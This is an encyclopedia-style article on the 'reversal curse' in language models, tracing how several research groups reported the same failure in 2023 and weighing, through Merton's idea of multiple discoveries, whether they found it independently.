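# Simultaneous independent discovery of language model failures

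## Language model failures and the idea of a multiple discovery

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. These programs fail in some odd ways, and on several occasions separate research groups have reported the same odd failure within weeks of each other. The clearest case is from September 2023. On 21 September, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) posted *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, a paper on what they called the reversal curse. They reported that a model trained on a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. For example, after training on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", it may be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. On 25 September, two other researchers posted *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), a broader study of what models can do with the facts they have stored.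 Among other things, they found that models almost never manage an "inverse search", which means starting from an attribute and naming the person who has it. The citation says 2025 because a conference published the study that year, and formal publication dates like this one are a poor guide to who found what when.

Sociologists of science call a discovery that two or more groups make independently a "multiple". They have long suspected that multiples are evidence about the state of a field, because a result that two groups reach in the same week looks like one that somebody was bound to reach. By that reasoning, the reversal curse was about to be reported anyway, and the group that reported it first made it known four days sooner. This may be right, but it needs much more support than two dates, and judging it requires some knowledge of how language models learn and how their failures are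 published.

### How a language model learns a fact

Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words or fragments of words. The list of all tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, usually by scanning a sample of text and merging the character sequences that appear together most often. A common word therefore gets its own token, while a rare surname is split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

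The model itself is a large mathematical function with, in most current cases, billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the probability that the model gives to the whole is a product of its successive predictions:

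p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's weights to make real text more probable. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and then changes every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. Training on the sentence about Scholz makes "the ninth Chancellor of Germany" more probable after "Olaf Scholz was". No term in the penalty scores the name as a continuation of the description, because the name comes first in this sentence. A person who learns the fact learns it in both directions at once. Whether a model does too has to be tested, and both September papers found that it mostly does not.

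Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model is trained on a very large body of general text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the regularity by which a few items in a language occur very often and most occur very rarely. Facts about obscure people are among the rare items, so even in a very large body of text, such a fact may well appear in one order only.

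Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of texts. It changes the weights the same way pretraining does but costs far less, so a small group can use it to add invented facts to a model, knowing that they were not in its earlier training data. Berglund's group did this, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data.

Information in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, does not change the weights and affects the model only during that conversation. If the prompt contains "A is B", a capable model can infer that B is A. The reversal curse concerns only facts stored in a model's weights, so anyone who tested models by typing the facts into the prompt would have missed it.

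The reversal curse is a good illustration of a failure mode, which is a repeatable way in which a language model gives wrong or strange output under conditions that can be stated. A wrong answer about a German chancellor counts as an instance of a failure mode only when somebody can say when the error will occur (the model saw the fact in one order during training, the question requires the other, and the prompt does not supply the answer) and other people can reproduce it. Researchers commonly use the term. *The Reversal Curse*, the paper of 21 September, also appeared at a 2023 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, subtitled "Failure Modes in the Age of Foundation Models".

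### How a failure becomes public

Most findings of this kind first appear on arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Moderators check that each submission is on topic and suitable. The date printed on a preprint is its submission date, and the public sees the paper somewhat later. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, papers submitted by 14:00 Eastern time generally go online at 20:00. The help page *Availability of submissions* adds that arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays and that moderation can cause further delay.

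These details matter because the interval in question is only four days. A finding's first public date is the day outsiders could first read it. A paper that reached arXiv before the afternoon cut-off on Thursday, 21 September 2023 would have gone online that evening. One that arrived an hour after the cut-off would have gone online on Sunday the 24th, a day after Berglund and his co-authors posted their paper's introduction on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Holidays can lengthen the delay. The server's *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020* shows that a paper submitted late on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving 2020 came out on Sunday evening, a delay as long as the whole interval between the two reversal papers. The four-day figure is best treated as accurate to within a day or two.

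Discussion on forums and social media moves faster still. By 24 September someone had proposed a mechanism for the reversal curse in a Twitter thread, and forum readers were soon arguing over whether the result should surprise anyone. Both happened before the date on Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, which is one reason why two reports that come close together cannot be assumed to be independent.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Allen-Zhu and Li's paper appeared in the ICLR proceedings a year later. The conference schedule lists their poster presentation for 24 April 2025, nineteen months after they posted the preprint. A historian who relied on the proceedings would date the two findings a year apart and have no reason to suspect a multiple discovery.

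There is also a lag between noticing a failure and reporting it. The reversal curse paper took the celebrities it asked models about from IMDb, a film database, and its reference list gives the access date as 28 June 2023. Work on the failure was therefore probably under way about twelve weeks before the preprint. Two of the authors had come across the failure while working on an earlier paper, and the group also carried out an information hazard review, a check on whether publication might do harm. Researchers also have to write the paper and check that the results hold on more than one model. With lags this long both before and after a failure is noticed, the gap between two groups' preprints could be months longer or shorter than the gap between their discoveries.

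### Multiples and singletons

The standard vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) used "multiples" as shorthand for independent multiple discoveries. A singleton, by contrast, is a discovery with only one known finder. Merton thought there had been thousands of multiples in the history of science. He built on a list of some 150 cases that the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas had compiled in 1922, and noted that the idea behind the list had been rediscovered repeatedly for centuries.

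The calculus is the most famous multiple discovery, but whether it counted as one was disputed. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the 1660s and kept it largely to himself. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. The two men had exchanged information about their methods during the 1670s, which left room for accusations of borrowing. In the first edition of his *Principia*, in 1687, Newton apparently accepted that Leibniz had made the discovery independently. He changed his mind after others stirred up the dispute. In 1712 the Royal Society published a report in Newton's favour that Newton himself had written, and the 1726 edition of the *Principia* omitted the passage acknowledging Leibniz. Historians now hold that the two discoveries were independent.

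The word "known" in the definition of a singleton matters just as much. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists later made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, cites this example from a 1961 paper by Merton, along with his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, singletons are the cases that need special explanation. In the London Review of Books, the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes Merton as arguing that scientists worry so much about priority because they know somebody else is close behind, and that a singleton is a discovery others would also have made if the first publication had not forestalled them.

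A doctoral student with half a draft about a language model failure might see the same failure reported on arXiv and drop the project, or turn it into a paper about a remedy. No record of the second discovery would survive, so any list of multiple discoveries will miss some. But this reasoning can fit any evidence. If two groups report a failure, that supports the view that discoveries are multiples, and if only one does, one can say that others were forestalled. A claim that others were forestalled needs evidence of their work (drafts, dated notes, abandoned code) before it counts for much in a particular case.

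### What a near-tie would have to show

Merton explained multiples by arguing that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. Such a discovery is ripe, meaning that several groups are likely to make it within a short time. A failure's counterfactual delay is the extra time that would have passed before it became known if its first finder had not reported it. If the reversal curse was ripe in the autumn of 2023, this delay was short. Taken at face value, the September dates put it at four days, and a researcher deciding whether to look for failures of this kind might reasonably conclude that the effort is better spent on something nobody else is about to find.

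Merton gave two reasons for caution. First, when we look back at a multiple, we know which scientists succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Two successes in three attempts would suggest a much easier discovery than two in three hundred, but both leave the same two papers. Second, making a discovery and getting it into circulation are separate achievements. Many published findings have gone unnoticed until somebody made them again, and a second or third report raises the chance that people will listen. Merton therefore rejected the idea that all but one of the co-discoverers are superfluous.

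The reversal curse supports his view, at least on circulation. Berglund and his co-authors reported a single result and gave it a memorable name. In the other paper, inverse search was one of four tasks, alongside retrieval, classification and comparison. Two months later, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) credited the "initial observation" to Berglund's group alone. By March 2024, Allen-Zhu himself had co-authored the paper on reverse training, which has "reversal curse" in its title, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) still uses the name. Researchers might have taken up the failure just as quickly if it had appeared only as the last of four tasks in a longer study. But the four-day gap measures only how soon a second report was available. Researchers might have paid that report less attention, so the true counterfactual delay could be considerably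 longer than four days.

To argue from two similar papers that a failure would soon have been discovered anyway, one has to show that both papers describe the same failure, that the discoveries were independent and close in time, and that the time was ripe for them.

It is hard to decide whether two reports describe the same failure, because researchers describe failures at different levels of generality. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* said the concept had remained "somewhat ambiguously defined" and proposed that a model shows the reversal curse when it can handle a statement linking a to b by a relation R but has difficulty with the inverse statement linking b to a. Many reports will count as the same discovery under a definition this broad, but a narrower one, such as one requiring that the correct name be no more likely than a random one, would exclude some of them.

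Independence means that each group would have made its finding without learning of the other's. The absence of citations between the groups is weak evidence of independence, because news travels quickly on forums and in private conversation. To judge whether the findings were close in time, we have to choose which dates to compare. The lags above suggest that the easiest dates to look up (submission and conference publication) are some time away from the dates that matter most.

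A failure can meet the other three conditions without having been ripe for discovery. Researchers post so many papers about language models that some pairs will match by luck. To call a failure ripe, one has to show that a change shortly before the discoveries, such as the release of a model that outsiders could fine-tune or a new interest in how models store facts, made discovery by several groups likely when it had been unlikely before.

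## The reversal curse: whether four groups found the same failure

Between August and October 2023, four groups posted evidence that what a language model learns from a sentence depends on the order of its parts. Two of the groups, Berglund and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li, posted in late September. About six weeks earlier, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto had noticed a similar effect while tracing which training texts shape a model's answers. In October, a group at the University of Cambridge came across it while studying how models learn definitions. The four groups measured different things, so how many of them found the same failure depends heavily on how one describes it.

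### Estimating what a training text contributes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), posted on 7 August, examines which training texts made a model more likely to give a particular answer. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one more text were added to its training data.

The direct approach would be to add the text, train the model again and compare. That is hopeless for a model with 52 billion weights, the largest in the study, so the method works from the finished model instead. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average penalty L over N training texts z₁, …, z_N. If an extra text z enters with a small weight ε, the best weights become

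θ*(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

The influence of z on some quantity f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The rightmost term, the gradient ∇L(z, θ*), points in the direction that would increase the penalty on the new text fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the overall penalty, measures how sharply the penalty on the existing training data rises as the weights move away from θ*. The gradient ∇f shows which changes in the weights make the answer more probable. A large positive result means that training on z would make the answer much more probable. Nobody can invert H exactly for a model of this size, so much of the paper describes an approximation that makes the calculation feasible.

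Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order by reading the most influential texts. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", these texts mentioned both the office and the man, and the office consistently came first. To test this, they wrote sentences about things that do not exist, such as Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia, so that the model could not already know the answer. Rewording the Pfaff sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last, but moving the name to the front cut the influence sharply. The remaining influence apparently came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone, because deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no difference.

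The effect also appeared in translation. On the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation task. When the researchers put each Mandarin sentence before its English counterpart, the influence fell to 0.030, roughly a fourfold drop. This is smaller than the tenfold or greater reduction they report for such passages in general. But Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence probably came from the mere presence of Mandarin. Above that baseline, pairing the sentences added 0.096 in the matching order and 0.010 in the reverse order.

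Influence functions describe small changes around a model's final weights, and the researchers stressed that their experiments concern this local estimate, not the full course of training. A model might still learn to generalize across word orders through some nonlinear process that the method cannot capture. The researchers also considered only some of the model's layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. The most important limitation for counting discoveries is that no model in these word-order experiments gave a wrong answer. The results suggest that a model trained on a fact in only one order would fail, but the researchers did not train one to test this.

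### Training models on facts in one order

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a virtual reality film. They then fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 and Llama-1 families on sentences that paired the names with the descriptions. There were three sets of 30 facts, with 30 phrasings of each fact in each order used. One set always put the name first, and another always put the description first. The third set presented each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible.

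For facts it had learned with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair because the scoring required an exact match, and a description is harder to match exactly than a name. A fairer comparison uses only prompts that ask for a name. On those, the model scored 96.7% for facts it had learned with the description first and 0.0% for facts it had learned with the name first.

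A model that scored zero might still have raised the probability of the correct name without making it the most probable answer. To check, the researchers compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data, in three fine-tuning runs at each of four model sizes. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more probable on average, the opposite of what partial learning would produce.

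They also tried to help the models by varying the training settings, enlarging the data set to 40,000 documents and replacing statements with instructions. When the instructions had the form "answer this question with this answer", Llama-1 models got more than 80% of held-out questions right. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, the models got less than 7% right, which the researchers attributed to chance. But when a statement was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse it almost every time.

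The experiment with real people is the better-known part of the paper, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied, so on those pairs the drop is from 100% to 33%. The scoring was also lenient, since one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

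Berglund and colleagues called the conclusions from this test tentative, mainly because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspected that the parent's name rarely comes before the celebrity's in that data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, which could have made it less likely to answer questions about somebody's relatives. The Llama-1 base models had no such training and showed a similar gap, so privacy training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But that comparison does not measure how often each order appeared in training, and GPT-4's success rate seemed to depend on the wording of the prompt.

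Allen-Zhu and Li avoided the problem by controlling all the training text. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, each with six attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city), and trained a small GPT-2-style model on them from scratch. They then asked ten kinds of inverse question, some giving one attribute and others all six. The model also trained on these questions and their correct answers for half of the people, so it had ample opportunity to learn the task. On the other half it scored almost zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and required only a first name, of which there were 400.

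In their control experiments, accuracy improved when they moved the person's name to the end of the biography, after the attributes. Shuffling the six sentences and repeating the full name in each did not help, even though the attributes in one sentence then came before the name in the next. This was probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence and never had to work it out from the attributes. If so, the failure depends less on word order than on what the model had to predict during training.

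They also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, where it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. This shows something different from the biography experiment. The sentences of a novel are memorized in order, and people also find it hard to recite a poem backwards. It would be more worrying if someone who knew that Anya Forger was born in Princeton could not recognize her from a full description.

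According to a footnote in the preprint's first version, Allen-Zhu and Li presented the work within Meta on 19 July and submitted it for internal review there on 18 September. The presentation came before any of the four papers was public, but it may not have included inverse search.

The Cambridge study reported a different effect. *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, October 2023) found that models absorb definitions more readily when they resemble ones that proved reliable earlier in training. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, which they called variables, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about these variables. Separate training examples defined some of the variables. Each definition contained a tag, a variable and the person it stood for, such as Cleopatra,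 and the tag indicated whether the definition was reliable. Later the researchers asked the model questions such as what the name of a variable was. They used the term out-of-context learning for cases where the definitions affected the answers without appearing in the prompt.

To check how robust the effect was, they tried all six possible orders of tag, variable and person. On questions about which person a variable stood for, they found no out-of-context learning in any of the three orders that put the variable after the person. They reported this result in the first version they posted, and described it as consistent with the "concurrently discovered" reversal curse. On questions of the kind the model had seen in training, it did seem to absorb reliable-looking definitions more readily in one of the orders with the person first, but the learning curves looked so different that the researchers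 suspected another cause.

| Report | Posted in 2023 | Training regime | Claim about order | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 7 August | Pretraining, with models of up to 52 billion parameters | A text has much influence only if words related to the prompt come before words related to the answer | Estimated influence of 0.116 in matching order and 0.030 in reverse, for one translation passage |
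| Berglund and colleagues | 21 September | Fine-tuning of GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts | A model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A" | 96.7% correct in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse; correct names no more probable than random ones |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 25 September | Training from scratch on synthetic biographies | A model cannot find a person from attributes unless the training text put the attributes first | Almost no correct answers to inverse questions, with improvement when the name came later |
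| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | October | Fine-tuning of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions | A definition that puts the variable after the person does not teach the model whom the variable stands for | No out-of-context learning in three of six word orders |

### How many groups found it

One can test whether two reports describe the same failure mode by writing down the condition under which it occurs and the output the model gives, then checking whether each group's experiment met that condition and recorded that output. The result changes with how the condition and output are worded.

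Defined narrowly, the failure is that a model trained on facts in one order gives the correct answer to a reversed question no more probability than a random answer. Only Berglund and colleagues showed this, so the reversal curse would be a singleton under this definition. Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy, which can be near zero even if the probability of the right name has increased somewhat.

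Requiring a comparison with a random name seems too strict. People care about the failure because the model cannot answer the question, and the comparison is a detail of one group's test. Suppose we instead define the failure as a model answering reliably when a question follows the order of its training text, and almost never when the question reverses it. Berglund and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li both showed this in controlled experiments. They used different models and kinds of training, which makes it more likely that they found a general failure and not a quirk of one group's fine-tuning settings.

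If a random string counts as a name, each definition used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues linked a name to what it stood for, and the model could use that link in only one direction. However, they were measuring whether definitions had any effect on the answers, and reversal was one of several checks on a different finding. It seems reasonable to count them as a third group that observed the failure, though they did not set out to establish it.

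The claim must be broad to include Grosse and colleagues. One broad version is that training on a text in which A comes before B helps a model predict B from A but hardly helps it predict A from B. All four groups have evidence for this, but it describes how models learn, not a wrong answer, so by the definition of a failure mode it is closer to a cause of the failure than to the failure itself.

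Older work also fits the broad wording. Berglund and colleagues cite a method by Meng and colleagues for editing a single fact in a model by changing its weights directly. The edits worked in only one direction, which suggests that a model may store an association differently depending on its direction. They also cite research by Geva and colleagues that describes models as storing facts as keys that lead to values, with no path back from the value to the key. Berglund and colleagues regard these findings as circumstantial evidence and their own experiment as a direct test. But if influence estimates are enough to make someone a finder of the broad claim, an edit that fails in reverse should be enough too. There would then be at least five finders instead of four, and the discovery would no longer fall entirely in the autumn of 2023.

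Two claims are also good candidates for one discovery when the same observation would prove both wrong. Suppose someone trained an ordinary model on facts with the name first, in a set-up like those of September 2023, and it then supplied the names when given only the descriptions. This would contradict both September papers and be hard to reconcile with the result on definitions. It would not contradict Grosse and colleagues, who had explicitly allowed for learning that their method could not detect. By this test, the September papers belong together and the August paper is somewhat separate.

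The groups' own descriptions of each other's work mostly agree with this. Berglund and colleagues wrote that Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same phenomenon, whereas they called the influence results complementary evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that a concurrent work had observed a similar "reverse curse". Krasheninnikov and colleagues were more generous to the August paper and cited it alongside Berglund's as a source for the reversal curse. (These citations show that some of the groups had seen each other's papers before posting, which matters for whether they worked independently.)

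The most defensible count is that two groups clearly found the reversal curse, a third can be counted with reservations, and a fourth found strong evidence of the underlying asymmetry. Four is a fair count only for the broad claim, which others had found earlier.

### Why models fail to reverse facts

There is more reason to treat the groups' results as one discovery if they have a common cause. The explanations given in 2023 were brief but consistent with each other. Allen-Zhu and Li attributed the failure to the left-to-right design of autoregressive models. They expected models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, to do somewhat better, though they thought such models had other problems retrieving facts.

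Berglund and colleagues suggested that when a model trains on "A is B", the update may change its internal representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help if the model were later asked about A. But the training loss covers only the prediction of B from A, so the researchers called the update "myopic".

Grosse and colleagues had suggested a similar mechanism in terms of layers. A model processes the words it has seen from the bottom layers upwards, and uses its top layers to work out the details of the next word. The lower layers represent George Washington when a sentence begins with his name, but the top layers have to produce the name when it is the answer to a question. Layers do not share weights, so a change to one set does not directly update the other.

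Later experiments support the idea that the model must be trained on the prediction it will need to make. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* compares ordinary next-token training with two methods that blank out parts of a sentence. One is BERT-style training, and the other, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an ordinary model to produce a complete sentence after a copy of it with some words missing. If the name is missing from the copy, the model is given the description before it has to produce the name.

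Next-token training still scored near 0% on reversed questions. In the simplest test, the researchers trained a model from scratch on 19,800 made-up facts in both directions and on 200 in only one. Even with so many examples of reversal, it could not reverse the remaining 200. The method with the blanked-out copy reached 99.5% on that test, and in a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model it reached 45.0% on invented celebrities of the kind Berglund's group had used. The BERT-style models scored 100% and 86.4%. (The celebrity scores come from models of very different design and size, so they are a poor guide to which method is better.)

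The researchers then stopped blanking out the entity that the reversed question would ask for, while still blanking out other parts of each sentence. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they could run this test, whether they trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned an existing one. So the model had to predict that particular entity during training, and seeing incomplete sentences was not enough. This would also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li gained nothing by repeating each person's name in every sentence. The same condition matters in both training regimes, which is a good reason to treat the two September findings as the same failure.

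Even the successful methods seem to leave a model with two separate entries for a fact, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* also examines the models' internal states and finds that a fact and its reverse lie far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The classifier could detect only linear structure, so the two entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

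The same paper places the curse in a wider class of failures, which Lampinen and colleagues described in 2025, in which models use facts from their weights less flexibly than facts from the prompt. If that is the right category, one could define the discovery even more broadly, and even more groups would count as having made it.

### Objections to the name, and the failure in current models

The word "is" often does not mean that two things are identical, so the shorthand "A is B" wrongly makes the reversal curse sound like a failure of elementary logic. "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not imply that a director is Daphne Barrington, and a model that drew this conclusion would be making a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and calls the shorthand potentially misleading. It proposes that a test should start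 from a fact A R B, where R is a relation, and ask for B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of". A test that only swaps A and B may check whether a model reverses statements that should not be reversed.

The objection is right about the slogan but only slightly weakens the experiments. Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit exactly one person, and their test with real celebrities used the proper inverse relation. Allen-Zhu and Li admitted that some of their questions had no unique answer, since many of their 100,000 people shared a birthday. But accuracy should have been well above zero anyway, and it was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes.

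Berglund and colleagues had also qualified the comparison with logic. A language model learns to predict what people would write, so it might in some sense have inferred that B is A and still not produce the sentence. They therefore described the curse as a failure to learn from a pattern in the training data. People who write "A is B" are more likely than chance to also write "B is A", often in the same document, and a good learner would pick up on this. This claim is more modest than calling the curse a failure of deduction, and easier to test.

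More recently, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) challenged the view that models lack the reverse association. It tests 13 models on direct and reversed questions about facts. Without answer options, nearly all of them recalled fewer facts in reverse. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. But in multiple-choice questions, the reversed version was easier for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The paper concludes that models have the reverse association but have trouble recalling it.

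The multiple-choice result does not show that a model has an association leading from the description to the name. When the correct name is among the options, the model can start from each name and check whether the description follows, which is the direction it was trained on. It could therefore pick the right option without the reverse association. This may also explain why the gap between direct and reversed questions narrows when models reason before answering, since they can write out candidate names and check each one. To show that the reverse association exists, one would have to find a trace of it when neither the prompt nor the model's own reasoning supplies the name. Berglund and colleagues looked for such a trace in GPT-3 and found none.

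On open questions, GPT-5's gap is about 9 percentage points, far smaller than the gap in the 2023 celebrity test. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between the gaps does not measure progress. Still, one would expect a modest gap if, as Golovneva and colleagues argued, the facts that appear in only one order are mainly obscure. Researchers are still looking for remedies, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). Ordinary next-token training still fails almost completely in controlled experiments, where researchers decide which order a model sees.

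## Whether the reversal curse groups worked independently

Owain Evans, who managed the project behind the reversal curse paper, wrote in a forum discussion that three concurrent projects "all independently discovered the Reversal Curse in some form". He meant his own group's work, the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues, and the Cambridge study of definitions by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. His statement carries some weight because it shares credit with other groups. But the three groups were in contact. Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse and two members of the Cambridge group, David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, for comments, and the Cambridge group thanks Evans and Grosse. Allen-Zhu and Li, whom Evans did not mention there, are the only ones with no visible tie to the others.

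### Four grades of independence

One group's finding is independent of another's if the first group would have made it at about the same time without learning of the second group's finding. The timing matters because almost any group would make the same finding eventually. Contact between the groups does not prove that one relied on the other, since they might talk every week without mentioning the result, or one might hear about it only after it already had the result.

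We can't test what either group would have found in 2023 without the other, so we have to judge their independence from what passed between them. The clearest case is no contact, where neither group had access to the other's people, drafts or talks. A weaker case is a shared stimulus, where both groups read the same earlier paper or took up the same method but neither knew of the other's result. This still meets the definition of independence, because one group would have read the earlier paper even if the other had never made its finding.

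Independence is harder to judge when the groups talked during the work. If one group heard of the other's finding before making its own, it may have been about to run the same experiment anyway, or it may have got the idea from the conversation. If a group instead reads the other's published paper and sets out to test or extend the result, its work is a replication. That may be very valuable, but it is not an independent discovery unless the group had started before the paper came out.

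### What acknowledgements can and cannot prove

An acknowledgement shows that the authors had some contact with the people they thank before finishing that version of their paper, but not when they talked or who told whom about what. Berglund and colleagues thank seventeen people for "valuable comments and critiques", which sounds like feedback on a draft. A draft would already have contained the finding, so the thanks are no reason to think that Grosse or the Cambridge researchers supplied it.

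Grosse's own paper was public by 7 August, so if he read the draft he commented on after that, it cannot have led him to his result. If Krueger and Krasheninnikov, who also commented, read the draft before Berglund's group posted it on 21 September, they knew of the reversal curse at least 32 days before the Cambridge group posted its own word-order result on 23 October. They may already have had that result when they read the draft. But they may also have read it, wondered whether their definitions would show the same effect, and tried the other five word orders, which would have been a fairly small addition to an experiment they had already built.

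The Cambridge acknowledgements are harder to date. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues thank Evans, Grosse and others for "helpful discussions and feedback". Authors can add names whenever they revise, so these discussions may have happened at any time up to then. Both groups also thank Lauro Langosco, so either could have heard about the other's work through Langosco.

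Both papers also credit the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, for computing support. This suggests that the two groups belonged to the same community of AI safety researchers. It is poor evidence that either knew about the other's results, because people who use the same computers do not normally read each other's files.

Contribution statements are more useful because they describe who did what. Berglund's group credits Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland with discovering the reversal curse while working on an earlier paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023). That paper studied whether models can reason from facts they saw in training when those facts are absent from the prompt. For example, one model learned to answer in German by combining facts from two separate training documents.

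In the comments on the forum post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, Evans explained that this worked only when the training data contained ten or more paraphrases of each fact. He added that the paraphrases probably varied the order of the key words, though he doubted this alone explained why they helped. Researchers studying which phrasings make a fact usable could easily come across the effect of word order on their own. However, this is the group's own account, and the contribution statement gives no date for the discovery.

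The Cambridge contribution statement is little help here because it does not record who suggested varying the word order or when. According to the statement, Krueger began with a "vague notion" of the project, which he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov turned into an experiment.

### Dates inside the papers

Some of the dates in the papers are earlier than the dates of posting, and they rule out certain kinds of borrowing.

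| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Berglund and colleagues consult IMDb's list of popular celebrities |
| 19 July | Allen-Zhu and Li present their work inside Meta |
| 7 August | Grosse and colleagues post their paper |
| 17 August | Berglund and colleagues consult OpenAI's web page on its API |
| 18 September | Allen-Zhu and Li circulate their first version inside Meta |
| 21 September | Berglund and colleagues post their paper |
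| 25 September | Allen-Zhu and Li post their paper |
| 23 October | Krasheninnikov and colleagues post their paper |

Berglund and colleagues were probably already studying reversed questions when Grosse's paper appeared, because they had consulted the celebrity list for their GPT-4 test 40 days earlier, in late June. Their description of their main experiment could suggest that it was a response to Grosse's paper. They write that the influence results seem to predict a failure to generalize, and that their own experiment "tests and confirms a closely related prediction". Grosse's paper may have influenced how they designed or presented later experiments, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea. Somebody could still have told them about the influence results privately before the end of June.

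Allen-Zhu and Li note that their first version circulated inside Meta on 18 September, three days before Berglund's group posted its paper. They must have revised the text later, because it now has a footnote about a "concurrent study" that called the effect the reversal curse. But they are unlikely to have added all of the inverse-search experiments between 21 and 25 September. They thank colleagues and engineers, none from the other three groups, and Berglund's group does not include either of them among the seventeen people it thanks. Acknowledgements can be incomplete, but together with the September date they are good evidence that the two groups had no contact.

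The case that Allen-Zhu and Li worked independently of Grosse is a little weaker, because Grosse's paper had been public for six weeks by 18 September. The July presentation would settle the matter if it covered inverse search, but it may not have. Still, they could have reached the question through their own work. In a companion study, which they call concurrent, they used synthetic biographies to test whether a model could give a person's attributes when asked about that person by name. Asking for the name from the attributes is the same test in reverse.

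### When two laboratories read the same paper

Berglund's group and the Cambridge group did have a common influence. In *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short guide to the research, Evans (2026) writes that Krasheninnikov's work influenced the definition of out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. He also credits the Cambridge group with first using the term "out-of-context".

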